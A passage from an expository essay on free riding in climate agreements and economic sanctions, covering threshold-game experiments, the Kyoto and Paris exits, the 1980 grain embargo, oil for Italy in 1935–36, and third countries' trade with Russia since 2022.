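| Online, groups of five, easier target | 100 tokens | 25 of 25 | 50–150 | 20 of 25 |
| Online, groups of five, harder target | 150 tokens | 16 of 25 | 100–200 | 7 of 25 |

Uncertainty reduced success every time, though only slightly for the easier online target, where the difference was borderline statistically significant. The reduction was smaller in the newer experiments than in Magdeburg, perhaps because their players could see what the others contributed in each round and respond.

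Certainty is not always enough, as more than a third of the groups with the harder online target missed it even though they knew exactly where it was. Reaching it took three-quarters of everyone's tokens and left each player with 10, compared with 20 for the easier target and 4 if nobody contributed. This fits Barrett's condition that the loss must be large relative to the cost of avoiding it. Hurlstone and colleagues told some other groups halfway through that the threshold was closer than they had thought. Those groups then contributed more, but only 28 to 36 per cent reached 150 tokens, about the same share as among groups that faced an uncertain high threshold from the start.

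Experiencing some of the damage early doesn't seem to help much either. In *Climate extreme events and climate change are enforced by extortionate freeriders*, Milinski and Innocenti ran the original game, again without communication, with 540 students in 90 groups of six. In 60 groups, every player also lost money whenever the group missed an interim target. The losses stayed at £1 in half of these groups and rose from £1 to £16 in the other half. Contributions increased before each interim target and then fell back, and these groups reached the final target about as often as the groups without interim losses.

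Of the 540 players, 190 gave less than an equal share. The others usually made up the difference, but they could rarely do so when four or five of the six players in a group gave too little. A group can therefore reach the threshold despite some free riding, as long as the remaining contributors have enough money to cover the shortfall.

The Max Planck Society's *‘Extortionate’ free riders undermine climate protection* (2026), a press release about the experiment, describes such players as a fixed type who "cannot be disciplined". The experiment doesn't support that, because the researchers classified players afterwards by how much they had given, and no player could penalise another.

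### What students can show about governments

Experiments like these can isolate a cause. The researchers in Magdeburg randomly assigned students to treatments that differed only in what the students knew about the threshold and the loss, so uncertainty about the threshold must have made cooperation collapse. But the researchers also chose the payoffs, so the results only show how people behave when a catastrophe would cost each of them more than preventing it, and governments may or may not see climate change that way.

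Martin, Timmons and Lunn (2026) reviewed 165 sources on climate games in *How well do economic games model collective climate action?* In 92 of the sources, all the players were students, while 21 used people with a more direct connection to the problem, such as policy-makers or workers in affected industries. They judge that threshold games map well onto treaty negotiations. They also note that most games begin with no history between the players and end in a single loss, whereas climate damage is already happening and will fall on different places at different times. Two of the studies they reviewed suggest that a person's behaviour in a game may be a poor guide even to whether they will pay for real emission cuts.

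Governments may do better than students because they can negotiate for years, employ experts to work out the consequences and threaten one another's trade. Other differences suggest they would do worse. There are almost 200 governments, and *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020), which compared groups of 3, 7 and 11, found that larger groups succeeded less often. The games also leave out states that obstruct cooperation, since missing the target hurts every player.

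Governments also act on behalf of other people. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (Milinski, Hilbe, Semmann and colleagues, 2016), 630 students played the climate game, some of them through representatives they had chosen. The students tended to choose representatives who gave little and left the others to make up the shortfall. If voters do the same, governments may be harder bargainers than the individuals in most of these experiments.

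Barrett and Dannenberg see a parallel to their results in the climate talks. In Copenhagen in 2009, governments agreed to keep warming below 2 degrees, then pledged cuts too small to achieve it. The parallel is close, but it is weak evidence that uncertainty about the threshold caused the shortfall. Ordinary free riding would produce the same gap between targets and pledges, and so would governments that answer mainly to industries and voters at home.

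## Do governments respond to free riding abroad or to interests at home?

In the treaty models, each country is a single decision-maker that weighs the cost of its own effort against its share of a global benefit. The political scientists Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argued in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020) that climate policy instead results from conflict within each country between groups that would gain from it and groups that would lose, and that free riding by other countries has little influence on it.

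### The case against free riding

Aklin and Mildenberger reasoned that if free riding were the main obstacle to climate action, governments would cut emissions when others cut and ease off when others eased off. Governments would also do very little until a treaty restrained free riders. The researchers found neither pattern in the history of climate policy.

The Kyoto Protocol is one of their examples. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any treaty that limited rich countries' emissions but not those of developing countries. George W. Bush's administration abandoned the protocol in March 2001, after heavy lobbying by the oil industry. But the two point out in BloombergQuint's *All Politics Is Local, Including Climate Politics* (2020) that other countries' commitments kept growing without the United States. The European Union went on to create a market in emission permits.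 American politicians often say that they object to China benefiting from US cuts. Mildenberger calls this a "rhetorical flourish to disguise just outright opposition".

Voters don't seem to insist that other countries match their own country's efforts either. Tingley and Tomz (2013), in *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, surveyed people in 26 countries and found little support for cutting fossil fuel use only if others did the same, though many respondents favoured sanctions against polluters. Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger, in *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, ran three experiments in ten high-emitting countries and found that a government's pledge raised support for ambitious policy in other countries only if the pledge was unconditional.

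Evidence against Aklin and Mildenberger's argument would include a government that had the votes at home for a carbon tax but dropped it because a rival had left a treaty, or opponents of climate policy who gave up their objections once other countries had met their conditions.

In *Comment*, Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023) replied that standard models of collective action predict neither matching nor inaction, so the historical record is not evidence against those models. Barrett's ten-country example supports this. Countries outside the agreement still abate a little, whatever the others do, and only members match one another. If each further unit of abatement brings a smaller benefit, outsiders abate less when others abate more, which is the opposite of matching.

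Aklin and Mildenberger (2023), in *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics*, argue that the burden of proof lies with their critics. They have a point, because if a theory fits any reaction to other countries' conduct, the reaction we observe can't support it. But the free-rider model does firmly predict that each country will make less effort than would be best for all of them together, and nothing in the history of the Kyoto Protocol contradicts that.

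### Countries' efforts move together

In *Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking*, Melnick (2025) tested whether a country does less when others do more, which is how he interpreted the free-rider view. He used a database of climate laws that 199 countries and the European Union adopted between 1990 and 2024. His regression compares each country with its own average and allows for a steady national trend. When the number of laws passed elsewhere doubles, a country's chance of passing at least one law the following year is about 19 percentage points higher. The average chance is 34 per cent.

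He found the same pattern in how strict policies are. One OECD index scores the environmental policies of 40 countries from 0 to 6, and another measure scores the climate policies of 49 countries and the European Union from 0 to 10. On both, when the other countries' average score is one point higher, a country's own score is more than 0.8 points higher a year later.

Melnick presents these results as correlations, not proof of influence. We would also see coefficients this close to one if cheap solar panels or a UN deadline had pushed every government in the same direction at once, without any of them reacting to the others. Controlling for a steady trend doesn't remove a surge that all countries share. The database also includes laws on adapting to climate change, which even a free rider has good reason to pass.

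American presidential elections offer a sharper test because they suddenly change what other governments can expect from a very large emitter. If governments did less when they expected others to do more, other countries should have passed more climate laws after Donald Trump's victory in 2016 and fewer after Joe Biden's in 2020. The chance that a country passed a climate law in a given month fell by 2 percentage points after Trump's victory. That is statistically indistinguishable from no change, and the margin of error rules out an increase of more than about 2 points. The chance rose by 7 points after Biden's victory, against an average of about 12 per cent.

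The 2016 result is evidence against the idea that other countries make up for American inaction, but it fits Barrett's simplest model, in which outsiders don't react at all. The 2020 result is harder to interpret because Melnick's estimate, which uses about four years of data on each side of the election, gives the most weight to the nearest months, and those include the pandemic and a deadline for new pledges under the Paris Agreement.

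Melnick built a model to explain why countries' efforts might rise together. In it, nobody knows how large the return on switching to clean energy will be. One country moves first, and its effort reveals how optimistic it is. In a simple example, suppose the second country's payoff is E√A − a, where A is the two countries' total effort, a is its own effort and E is the return it expects. It does best by bringing the total up to (E/2)². If E is 4, its target is a total of 4, so it contributes 3 when the first country contributes 1. If the first country contributes 2 and E stays at 4, the second free rides by cutting its contribution to 2. But if it infers from the larger effort that E is 5, its target rises to 6.25 and it contributes 4.25.

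Melnick also found that countries have stricter policies when their publics give climate change a higher priority. This finding fits his model and Aklin and Mildenberger's account equally well.

### A contest between owners

*Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change* (Colgan, Green and Hale, 2020) traces the winners and losers to the assets people own. Some assets, such as oil fields, coal plants and cattle farms, speed up climate change and lose value when governments restrict emissions. Others, such as coastal property and fisheries, lose value as the planet warms. Assets here include skills, so a coal miner who can't easily retrain is in much the same position as a mine owner.

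Each side lobbies for policies that protect its assets, and richer owners have more influence. A policy that reduces the value of oil fields therefore weakens the owners who will oppose the next one, while blocking it keeps them strong. This is why Colgan and colleagues think climate policy can reinforce itself in either direction. They also expect the conflict to become more bitter, because some of these assets could lose all their value. In the Polish town of Bełchatów, for example, a coal mine and power plants directly employ 8,000 people, and the rest of the town's 60,000 residents depend on them indirectly.

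The theory predicts that countries exporting oil or coal will obstruct climate action where fossil fuels dominate the economy and their owners can't divest without heavy losses. Saudi Arabia, the clearest case, worked to undermine the UN scientific report on limiting warming to 1.5 degrees, although a free rider would have welcomed anything that encouraged other countries to cut emissions. Where both kinds of asset matter, as in Canada, Colgan and colleagues expect a more intense contest at home. Norway exports a lot of oil but still favours climate policy, which they attribute partly to its culture and partly to its decision to move its oil wealth into an investment fund.

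Owners of property threatened by climate change have so far been weak opponents. According to a critique published by E-International Relations, even insurance companies have not consistently pushed for strong climate policy, and emissions take a decade or more to have their full effect.

Free riding probably adds to this weakness. A homeowner in Miami gains from emission cuts anywhere in the world, and American cuts alone would protect the house only slightly. An American coal company, however, bears the full cost of an American law. Because most of the benefit of any national climate policy goes abroad, its supporters at home have less to gain from it. The two explanations are therefore compatible, and fossil fuel interests may be influential partly because the problem is global.

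### Canada and Kyoto

Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol in December 2002, 21 months after the United States abandoned it. Canada promised that its emissions from 2008 to 2012 would average 6 per cent below their 1990 level. In 2009 they were about 17 per cent above that level. In December 2011 the government announced that Canada would withdraw, and the withdrawal took effect a year later, just before the target period ended.

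American policy on Kyoto can't explain why Canada both ratified the protocol and later withdrew, because the United States was outside it the whole time. Canada ratified under a Liberal government and withdrew under a Conservative one whose strongest support was in oil-producing Alberta. In 2018 another Liberal government passed a national carbon price into law while the United States was preparing to leave the Paris Agreement. This evidence favours domestic interests over free riding abroad as the explanation.

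But emissions rose under the Liberals too, and the Liberals did little to meet the target they had accepted. The party in power decided whether Canada belonged to the treaty, but the failure to cut emissions lasted through several governments. The free-rider model explains that failure better. It also explains why leaving was attractive, because Canada could avoid the cost of compliance. The environment minister, Peter Kent, put that cost at about 14 billion Canadian dollars, mostly for buying emission credits abroad.

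Canada also paid attention to its main trading partner, the United States. In 2010 it replaced its emissions target for 2020 with the American one, a cut of 17 per cent from the 2005 level, and said it was aligning the two. This is the kind of matching that Aklin and Mildenberger say is missing, though Canada probably did it to protect its industry from American competition.

### The United States and Paris

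The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. The table lists the main steps, mostly from a timeline by Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program (EELP).

| Date | President | Step |
|---|---|---|
| October 1992 | George H. W. Bush, Republican | Ratifies the UN climate convention |
| March 2001 | George W. Bush, Republican | Abandons the Kyoto Protocol |
| September 2016 | Barack Obama, Democrat | Joins the Paris Agreement |
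| November 2020 | Donald Trump, Republican | Leaves it |
| February 2021 | Joe Biden, Democrat | Rejoins |
| January 2026 | Donald Trump, Republican | Leaves again |
| February 2027 | Donald Trump, Republican | Exit from the UN climate convention due to take effect |

Since 2001, every change of direction has followed a change of party in the White House, while other countries' efforts did not swing in the same way. The Paris Agreement also met much of the Senate's 1997 complaint, because China and India made pledges under it. In September 2020 China promised to reduce its net emissions to zero by 2060, and the Trump administration let its withdrawal go ahead six weeks later. Opponents could reply that the Chinese pledges were weak and unenforceable. Even so, they hardly changed their position when other countries did more, which supports Mildenberger's suspicion that free riding was a pretext.

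A free rider also has little reason to leave an agreement like Paris. Each country chooses its own target and faces no penalty for missing it, so a government that wanted to save money could stay in and do nothing. The United States saved very little by leaving, unlike Canada, which avoided a large bill by leaving Kyoto.

The convention requires even less. Trump ordered the US exit on 7 January 2026, and the United Nations received the formal notice on 27 February. By then, according to Carbon Brief's *What Trump’s US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean for climate* (2026), the United States had stopped reporting its emissions, funding the convention and attending its summits.

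Leaving the convention could, however, make it harder for a later president to return, and only its members can belong to the Paris Agreement. The Senate approved the convention unanimously in 1992, and lawyers disagree about whether a president could rejoin based on that vote or would need a new two-thirds majority. EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026) reports Representative Yassamin Ansari's prediction at the November 2026 climate summit that the country would need a Democratic administration in 2029 to resume its leadership. The exit therefore makes more sense as a move in a domestic conflict than as free riding on other countries.

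Some American conduct is obstruction rather than free riding. In 2025 the Trump administration threatened tariffs and visa restrictions against governments that backed a plan to cut shipping emissions. AFP's *Trump pulls US out of key climate treaty, science body* (2026) reports that Trump's policy had fully backed fossil fuels at home. Colgan and colleagues' theory would lead us to expect support for fossil fuels at home and obstruction abroad to occur together.

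### After the American exits

Other governments pressed on with Kyoto after the United States left. They reached a deal in Bonn four months later, in July 2001, and the protocol came into force in 2005, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *UN Climate Talks*. But they accepted a weaker treaty to get there. The protocol needed ratification by countries that together produced 55 per cent of industrialised countries' emissions in 1990. Without the United States, it could hardly reach that level unless both Japan and Russia joined. Japan, Russia and Canada used this leverage to win more credit for the carbon that their forests absorb.

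In December 2020, a month after the United States first left the Paris Agreement, 75 countries announced stronger climate commitments. BloombergQuint's article presents this as evidence against the free-rider view, but Biden had already won the election and promised to rejoin, so those governments had good reason to expect American cooperation.

In *Does the world free ride on US pledges*, Houser, Larsen and Greenstone compared the cuts countries had pledged with what their emissions would otherwise have been. For every tonne the United States pledged to cut, the rest of the world pledged between 2.5 and 10.8 tonnes. They suggest that American pledges can prompt other countries to make their own. However, the United States produced roughly an eighth of the world's emissions at the time, so the ratio would have been about 7 if every country had pledged the same percentage cut without considering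 anyone else.

Early figures since the second exit don't show a general retreat. The UN Environment Programme estimated that American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, about 70 per cent of the combined increase in the 124 countries where emissions grew. Emissions fell or grew more slowly in all the other top 20 economies, according to KSL's *US is a big reason for the world losing ground* (2026). But a country's emissions in 2025 mostly reflect power plants and policies from earlier years, so any effect of the exit on other governments would take longer to appear. Jake Schmidt of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, told Carbon Brief that reluctant governments could eventually use a long American absence as an excuse.

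Other countries have made up for the United States in one small area. When it stopped funding the UN's climate science panel in 2017, they increased their own contributions. The panel costs very little compared with cutting emissions, and a few governments can fund it by themselves.

### What would change a government's conduct

Free riding best explains defection that persists whoever is in power, such as Canada's failure to cut its emissions. The remedy is penalties, or cuts that depend on other states cutting too. Conflict at home better explains sudden reversals and obstruction, and the remedy is to change the balance between domestic winners and losers.

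Colgan and colleagues think governments have paid too little attention to compensating the losers. They point out that Britain paid slave-owners when it abolished slavery, while in the United States the failure to reach a bargain led to civil war. But owners who expect a better offer later have a reason to refuse the first. Another approach is to strengthen the winners. Hale (2018), in *Catalytic cooperation*, proposes agreements that help willing countries start early, so costs fall and more groups elsewhere come to want the same policies. Melnick proposes that international institutions spread information about which green investments have paid off.

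The wrong remedy can make matters worse. If other countries threaten to cut emissions less unless an oil exporter joins them, they are offering the exporter what it wants. A tariff might work whether a government is responding to free riding abroad or to interests at home, because it also gives companies that sell abroad a reason to lobby against the domestic fossil fuel industry.

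## Why do resource exporters refuse to join sanctions?

Governments have an incentive to free ride on economic sanctions, because joining means giving up profitable trade, while countries that keep trading still benefit if the sanctions succeed. The gain from staying out grows as more countries comply, unlike in Barrett's ten-country climate example, where the gain from shirking is the same however much others do.

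Suppose five countries each sell a warring state one cargo of grain a year at a profit of 10. Whenever one of them stops, the buyer bids up the price and each remaining seller earns 5 more. An embargo by all five would end the war, and peace is worth 20 to each of them, but the embargo fails if anyone keeps selling. All five would do better by joining, since each would get 20 instead of 10. But once four have joined, the fifth keeps selling because it can earn 10 + (4 × 5) = 30, more than the 20 it would get from peace.

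The example exaggerates an exporter's loss from joining sanctions, because the exporter can usually sell its grain or oil to another buyer. Its main loss is the higher price that the sanctioned country would have paid.

A resource exporter can weaken sanctions by selling the target what others withhold, as Argentina did with grain in 1980. When the target is an exporter, other producers can decline to replace its supply, as Saudi Arabia did after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Importers must then either keep buying from the target or pay more. Declining to replace supply is very hard to forbid because it involves no dealings with the target. An exporter can also serve as a route for goods and money, as the United Arab Emirates has done for Iran and Russia.

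### The grain embargo of 1980

In October 1979, after a disastrous Soviet harvest, the United States agreed to let the Soviet Union buy up to 25 million tonnes of American wheat and corn over the following year. After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December, President Jimmy Carter cancelled 17 million tonnes of this grain on 4 January 1980, leaving only the 8 million that an earlier agreement guaranteed. He also stopped sales of soybeans, meat and other farm products. He expected the Soviet Union to run short of animal feed and then of meat.

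Eight days later, American officials met the other main grain exporters in Washington. According to Cochrane (1980), in *The Partial Suspension of Grain Sales to the USSR*, Canada, Australia and the European Community agreed not to replace the American grain, but Argentina did not. However, American officials told Congress's auditor, GAO (1981), that all of them had informally agreed to cooperate. Robert Gates's *Cabinet Meeting on Grain Embargo* (1981), a CIA memo, encloses a State Department paper that may explain the difference. According to that paper, the United States had not consulted Argentina before announcing the embargo, and Argentina publicly rejected cooperation, gave confidential assurances that it would limit its sales, and then exceeded the limit.

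At first Argentina's government only had to leave its private grain traders alone. Then in July 1980 it signed a five-year agreement to supply 4.5 million tonnes of corn, sorghum and soybeans a year. According to the CIA's *World Grain* (1982), the agreement protected these quantities from any later embargo.

Argentina's military rulers refused to join the American grain embargo against the Soviet Union, although they were fiercely anti-communist. They resented Carter's criticism of their human rights record, but they also had a good commercial reason to refuse. The Heritage Foundation's *The Soviet Grain Embargo* (1981), which argued for a tougher embargo, reports that the Soviet Union paid Argentina almost 25 cents more than the American price. If that was per bushel, it was about a tenth of the price of corn. Canadian exporters estimated that their own restraint cost them 50 to 57 cents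 a bushel.

Argentina sold less grain to countries including Italy, Spain and Japan so that it could supply the Soviet Union, and the United States sold more to all three. Total American grain exports reached a record that year. The US agriculture department's *Embargoes, Surplus Disposal, and U.S. Agriculture* (1986) concluded that the embargo had barely changed the level of American or world trade but had changed who sold to whom.

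Figures from USITC, the US trade commission, show where the Soviet Union got its grain, in millions of tonnes per calendar year.

| Supplier | 1979 | 1980 | 1981 | 1982 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18.4 | 7.3 | 9.5 | 12.5 |
| Argentina | 1.5 | 5.4 | 10.5 | 6.1 |
| Canada | 2.9 | 6.7 | 8.6 | 9.6 |
| Australia | 1.6 | 4.3 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Others | 2.3 | 4.2 | 7.6 | 5.2 |
| Total | 26.7 | 27.9 | 38.2 | 35.5 |

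Canada and Australia had promised restraint during the US grain embargo, yet their combined sales to the Soviet Union rose by 6.5 million tonnes in 1980, compared with 3.9 million for Argentina. Much of this increase would have happened anyway, because the Soviet harvest had failed. GAO cites an official estimate that in the year to June 1980 Argentina shipped 2.1 million tonnes more than it would have without the embargo, while Canada, Australia and the European Community together shipped an extra 1.8 million. But they soon weakened their promise, agreeing only to keep sales at "normal" levels, which nobody defined, and in November 1980 Canada decided to sell the Soviet Union record amounts.

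By that estimate the embargo cut off 12 million tonnes in the year to June 1980, and other suppliers replaced 5.7 million. The Christian Science Monitor's *The grain embargo did pinch the Russians* puts the replacement much higher, at 15 of the 17 million tonnes, but that figure includes grain the Soviet Union saved by exporting less to its allies. It also notes that the replacement was mostly wheat. Most of the embargoed grain was corn, which makes better animal feed.

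Some American grain may also have reached the Soviet Union through European ports. By the end of 1980 investigators had looked into 15 alleged cases and closed 12 without proving a violation. Grain looks much the same wherever it comes from, and American officials had little authority over a cargo once it was unloaded abroad.

Gates estimated that by October 1981 the embargo would have cost the Soviet Union nearly $1 billion in higher prices, extra shipping and substitutes, and reduced its meat supply by almost 4 per cent. But GAO found that Soviet citizens were eating about as much meat as the year before, because the government had drawn on its grain stocks and imported a record amount of meat. In *Effects on the USSR of the 1980 U.S. Embargo on Agricultural Exports*, Zeimetz also found little short-term effect on livestock. The embargo didn't cause the slaughter of unfed animals that Carter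 had predicted.

The US government spent heavily to protect its own farmers and traders from the embargo. It took over the cancelled Soviet contracts, lost about $475 million reselling them, and bought another $978 million of grain. Corn prices in Chicago recovered within about a month, but wheat stayed weak for most of 1980, and American farm leaders turned against the embargo. Argentina's farmers could expect no such help if their government joined it.

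Ronald Reagan, who had criticised the embargo, lifted it on 24 April 1981, while Soviet troops were still in Afghanistan. That summer, his officials agreed to sell the Soviet Union 6 million tonnes beyond the usual 8 million, according to Time's *A grain deal with the Soviets may benefit both sides*. *Reagan's grain decision still mystifies* had reported in May that Moscow was already buying more from Argentina. The Christian Science Monitor's *Grain deal helps Soviets edge out US as Argentina's top trade partner* appeared in October, by which time Canada had also signed a five-year agreement. The American share of Soviet grain imports fell from 69 per cent in 1979 to 35 per cent in 1982. An exporter that refuses to join an embargo may therefore gain a customer for years, as well as a higher price while the embargo lasts.

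### Oil for Italy, 1935–36

Argentina had no legal duty to join Carter's embargo, but members of the League of Nations, the forerunner of the UN, had to cut off trade with any member that went to war in breach of the League's rules. Italy did so in October 1935 by invading Ethiopia. From November, about fifty countries stopped buying Italian goods, lending Italy money, and selling it arms, rubber, tin and certain other materials. They kept selling it oil, although Italy produced almost none and its army could not have fought for long without it.

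The United States was the world's largest oil producer and did not belong to the League. Its government asked American companies not to sell Italy more than usual, but it had no legal power to stop them, and their shipments rose. Any League member that withheld its oil therefore risked losing customers to American companies. Romania, a major supplier, was willing to stop selling to Italy if the other producers did too, as in the assurance game.

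In February 1936 the League's experts reported that an embargo by all suppliers would take effect in three to three and a half months. They thought it would be just as effective if the United States kept its exports at their normal level. So the League needed only modest restraint from the most important non-member, but could not count on getting it.

American oil was one obstacle to the League's proposed oil embargo on Italy, but probably not the main one. Britain and France feared that the Italian dictator, Benito Mussolini, would treat an embargo as an act of war, and France wanted Italy's help against Germany. In December 1935, when the League was due to consider the embargo, their foreign ministers were drafting a plan to give Italy much of Ethiopia. The American sales gave both governments a publicly acceptable reason to delay a step they already wanted to avoid.

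Italian troops took the Ethiopian capital in May 1936, and the League dropped its sanctions in July. Mussolini reportedly told Hitler later that an oil embargo would have forced him to withdraw within a week. His claim is hard to believe, because Italy had stocks of oil and experts expected an embargo to take months to work.

### Profit and politics

*Why Busted Sanctions Lead to Broken Sanctions Policies*, political scientist Bryan Early's introduction to a 2015 book, distinguishes two motives for helping a sanctioned country. Some states trade with the country for profit. Private firms usually lead this trade, and their governments protect or tolerate them. Other states give the country aid because they want the sanctions to fail, as the Soviet Union did with Cuba.

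Aid is expensive, so Early expected it to be rare. He argued that a government would give large amounts only if it had a strong political motive and money to spare, and could not achieve the same result through trade. The Soviet Union, Cold War China and Venezuela all met these conditions when they aided Cuba. After the Cold War, China no longer did, because it could trade profitably with Cuba, but it gave aid as well. Early revised his theory to allow for governments that do both.

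Early tested the theory on 96 cases of American sanctions between 1950 and 2002. Sanctions were much less likely to succeed when the target had even one major trading partner of this kind, or when it received a surplus of foreign aid. They were more likely to succeed when the target's aid suddenly fell. Most earlier studies had found no such effect, but they recorded only whether a target had received significant outside help at any time, while Early measured how trade and aid changed over the course of the sanctions.

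The results don't prove that outside trade made the sanctions fail. Traders may prefer targets that look likely to hold out, and sanctions that drag on give new trade more time to grow. However, access to other suppliers very likely has some effect on whether a government gives in.

Early also found that American allies were far more likely than other countries to trade heavily with the targets of American sanctions. He argues that an alliance protects a country's firms because Washington is reluctant to punish an ally. After the United States imposed sanctions on South Africa in 1985, Britain, Italy, Japan and West Germany all increased their trade with it, even though they had imposed limited sanctions of their own.

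The UAE became a military ally of the United States in 1994, and its trade with Iran grew faster afterward. In 2012, when Western sanctions had shut Iran out of much of the banking system, Iran used Turkey's payments for Iranian natural gas to buy Turkish gold. Once direct shipments attracted attention, couriers flew the gold to Dubai, often in their hand luggage, because UAE rules let each visitor bring in up to 50 kilograms. Turkey's gold exports to the UAE rose from $7 million in July to $1.9 billion in August.

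According to Early, tighter American sanctions on Iran in the 1990s seemed mainly to increase Emirati profits. A country in this position would lose money if the sanctions ended, whether because they succeeded and Iran's trade returned to normal or because Washington gave up and lifted them. It gains most from sanctions that last and don't work, so it has something in common with an obstructing state even if it shares the sanctions' aims.

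### Russia since 2022

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union, Britain, Japan and others imposed sanctions. *Illuminating the Role of Third-Country Jurisdictions in Sanctions Evasion and Avoidance (SEA)* (O'Shea, Allison and colleagues, 2023) used trade data and press reports from the first year of the war to study 13 countries that might help Russia get round them, including the five discussed here. It found that a country was more likely to be involved if it depended economically on Russia, sympathised with it politically, or had the ports, banks and corporate services that such trade needs. This commercial capacity mattered a great deal. Four of the 13 countries were EU members, whose governments had adopted the sanctions themselves. The study relied on publicly reported cases, so it will have missed evasion that nobody noticed.

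**Saudi Arabia** could have weakened Russia most by pumping more oil. Instead, in October 2022, the oil producers' group OPEC+, which Saudi Arabia and Russia lead, cut its production target by 2 million barrels a day, about 2 per cent of world supply. Two months later, the EU's ban on seaborne Russian crude and the Western cap on its price took effect. The US government, which had asked for the cut to be delayed, accused Saudi Arabia of siding with Russia, but the Saudi government said its reasons were purely economic.

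Saudi Arabia's later conduct mostly supports that explanation. In July 2023 it cut its output by another million barrels a day, bearing most of the cost of supporting the price. During 2025 OPEC+ members raised their targets by nearly 3 million barrels a day, though Russia was still at war and would have preferred higher prices. Saudi Arabia also profited from the sanctions more directly. In the second quarter of 2022 it doubled its imports of cheap Russian fuel oil to about 650,000 tonnes, which it could burn in power stations while exporting its own crude.

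The UAE again served as a route around sanctions. London and other Western markets closed to Russian gold, and the UAE imported about 76 tonnes of it in the year after the invasion, up from just over one tonne in 2021. Many traders in Russian oil moved from Switzerland to Dubai. This is largely what Early's theory predicts for an American ally with a large port, low taxes and few checks on new companies.

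Kazakhstan is in a weaker position. It shares a customs union and a border of more than 7,000 kilometres with Russia, and sends about four-fifths of its oil exports through a pipeline to a Russian port. In July 2022, a day after President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev offered to help supply Europe with energy, a Russian court ordered the pipeline to close for 30 days. A higher court soon reversed the order, but Kazakhstan had seen what it might lose by joining the sanctions. Its reported exports of advanced computer chips to Russia rose from $12,000 in 2021 to $3.7 million in 2022. It has since begun tracking goods bound for Russia, and Tokayev has said his country will follow the sanctions, partly because its companies would otherwise risk secondary sanctions.

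Indonesia's trade with Russia grew from about $2.7 billion in 2021 to about $3.6 billion in 2022. It refused to exclude Russia from the G20 summit it hosted that year, and in December 2025 it signed a trade agreement with the Russian-led customs union. But Indonesia's main exports to Russia include palm oil, which Western governments never banned. Trade in such goods keeps Russia's economy connected to the world without evading sanctions.

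**South Africa** has made little profit from the sanctions. Russia accounts for well under 1 per cent of its trade, while Europe and the United States are among its largest markets. Even so, it held naval exercises with Russia and China in February 2023, on the anniversary of the invasion. Since it has also given Russia no significant aid, neither of the motives Early describes fits well. Its governing party's old ties to Moscow, which supported the struggle against apartheid, are a better explanation.

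The 2026 war with Iran has limited what Gulf exporters can ship by reducing traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, which carried about a fifth of the world's oil in peacetime. Saudi Arabia and the UAE have pipelines that bypass the strait, but these can't carry all their exports. Spare wells can't replace Russian supply when their oil is stuck behind the strait, so Saudi Arabia's failure to replace it is no longer good evidence of defection. Russia exports from the Baltic, the Black Sea and the Pacific, and importers that lose Gulf oil have more reason to buy from it. The disruption also makes it harder to ship goods through Dubai's main port, which lies inside the Gulf, but people can still register companies and move money in Dubai.

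### The reasons governments give

Most of these governments did not side with Russia at the United Nations in the first weeks of the war, but they were unwilling to do much more than make statements.

| Country | Condemn the invasion (March 2022) | Suspend Russia from the Human Rights Council (April 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | For | Abstained |
| UAE | For | Abstained |
| Indonesia | For | Abstained |
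| Kazakhstan | Abstained | Against |
| South Africa | Abstained | Abstained |

One reason resource exporters give for refusing to join the sanctions is non-alignment, the policy of staying out of conflicts between great powers. Some of their conduct fits this policy. Saudi Arabia pledged $400 million in aid to Ukraine, the UAE has mediated prisoner exchanges, and Kazakhstan has refused to recognise the breakaway regions that Russia set up in eastern Ukraine. But a country can stay neutral while keeping its trade with Russia at roughly the pre-war level, so profit better explains the jump in Russian gold sales to the UAE.

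The governments also say that only the UN Security Council can oblige them to impose sanctions. They are legally correct, but Russia can veto any resolution against itself, so a government that insists on a mandate will never have to act against Russia. They have not always waited for a mandate. Saudi Arabia and the UAE cut off trade with Qatar from 2017 to 2021 without one. The African National Congress, which has led South Africa's governments since 1994, campaigned for trade sanctions against apartheid that the Security Council never ordered. A mandate would probably help, but League of Nations members had a legal duty to act against Italy and still sold it oil.

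A third complaint is that Western governments enforce the rules selectively. They did not impose comparable sanctions on the United States for invading Iraq in 2003, or on Israel for its war in Gaza, and this gives other countries less reason to believe that their sacrifice would uphold a general rule. South Africa can point to the case it brought against Israel at the International Court of Justice in 2023, though it was selective too when it abstained on Ukraine. The complaint explains much less about the refusal of the UAE, which kept trading with Israel throughout the Gaza war.

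The most sympathetic reason is the need for affordable food and energy. Indonesia imports large amounts of wheat and more oil than it exports, so higher prices hurt its consumers. Western sanctions exempted food and fertiliser, but some banks and shipping companies avoided Russian cargoes anyway. This need does not explain trade in gold or computer chips, and Saudi Arabia and the UAE have no shortage of energy. Western governments could find out how much need matters by offering replacement supplies at the price Russia charges. A country short of fuel or grain would have good reason to accept, but the offer would do little for one that made its money from re-exports.

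## How much can non-participants undo?

In Barrett's ten-country example, outsiders abate one unit each whatever the members do, so they don't cancel any of the members' abatement. In a real fuel market, outsiders often cancel some of it, usually without meaning to, because when a coalition burns less oil, the world price falls and people elsewhere buy more.

When a coalition cuts its emissions, outsiders may emit more, which economists call leakage. *Carbon leakage in a small open economy* (2020) defines the leakage rate as the rise in foreign emissions divided by the fall in domestic ones. At a rate of 30 per cent, outsiders emit 30 more tonnes for every 100 tonnes the coalition cuts. This loss is in addition to the loss from free riding. Harstad (2019), in *Supply-side environmental policy*, notes that leakage can arise on either side of the market, because outsiders consume more fuel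 when a coalition consumes less and produce more when it produces less.

### Deriving the leakage rate

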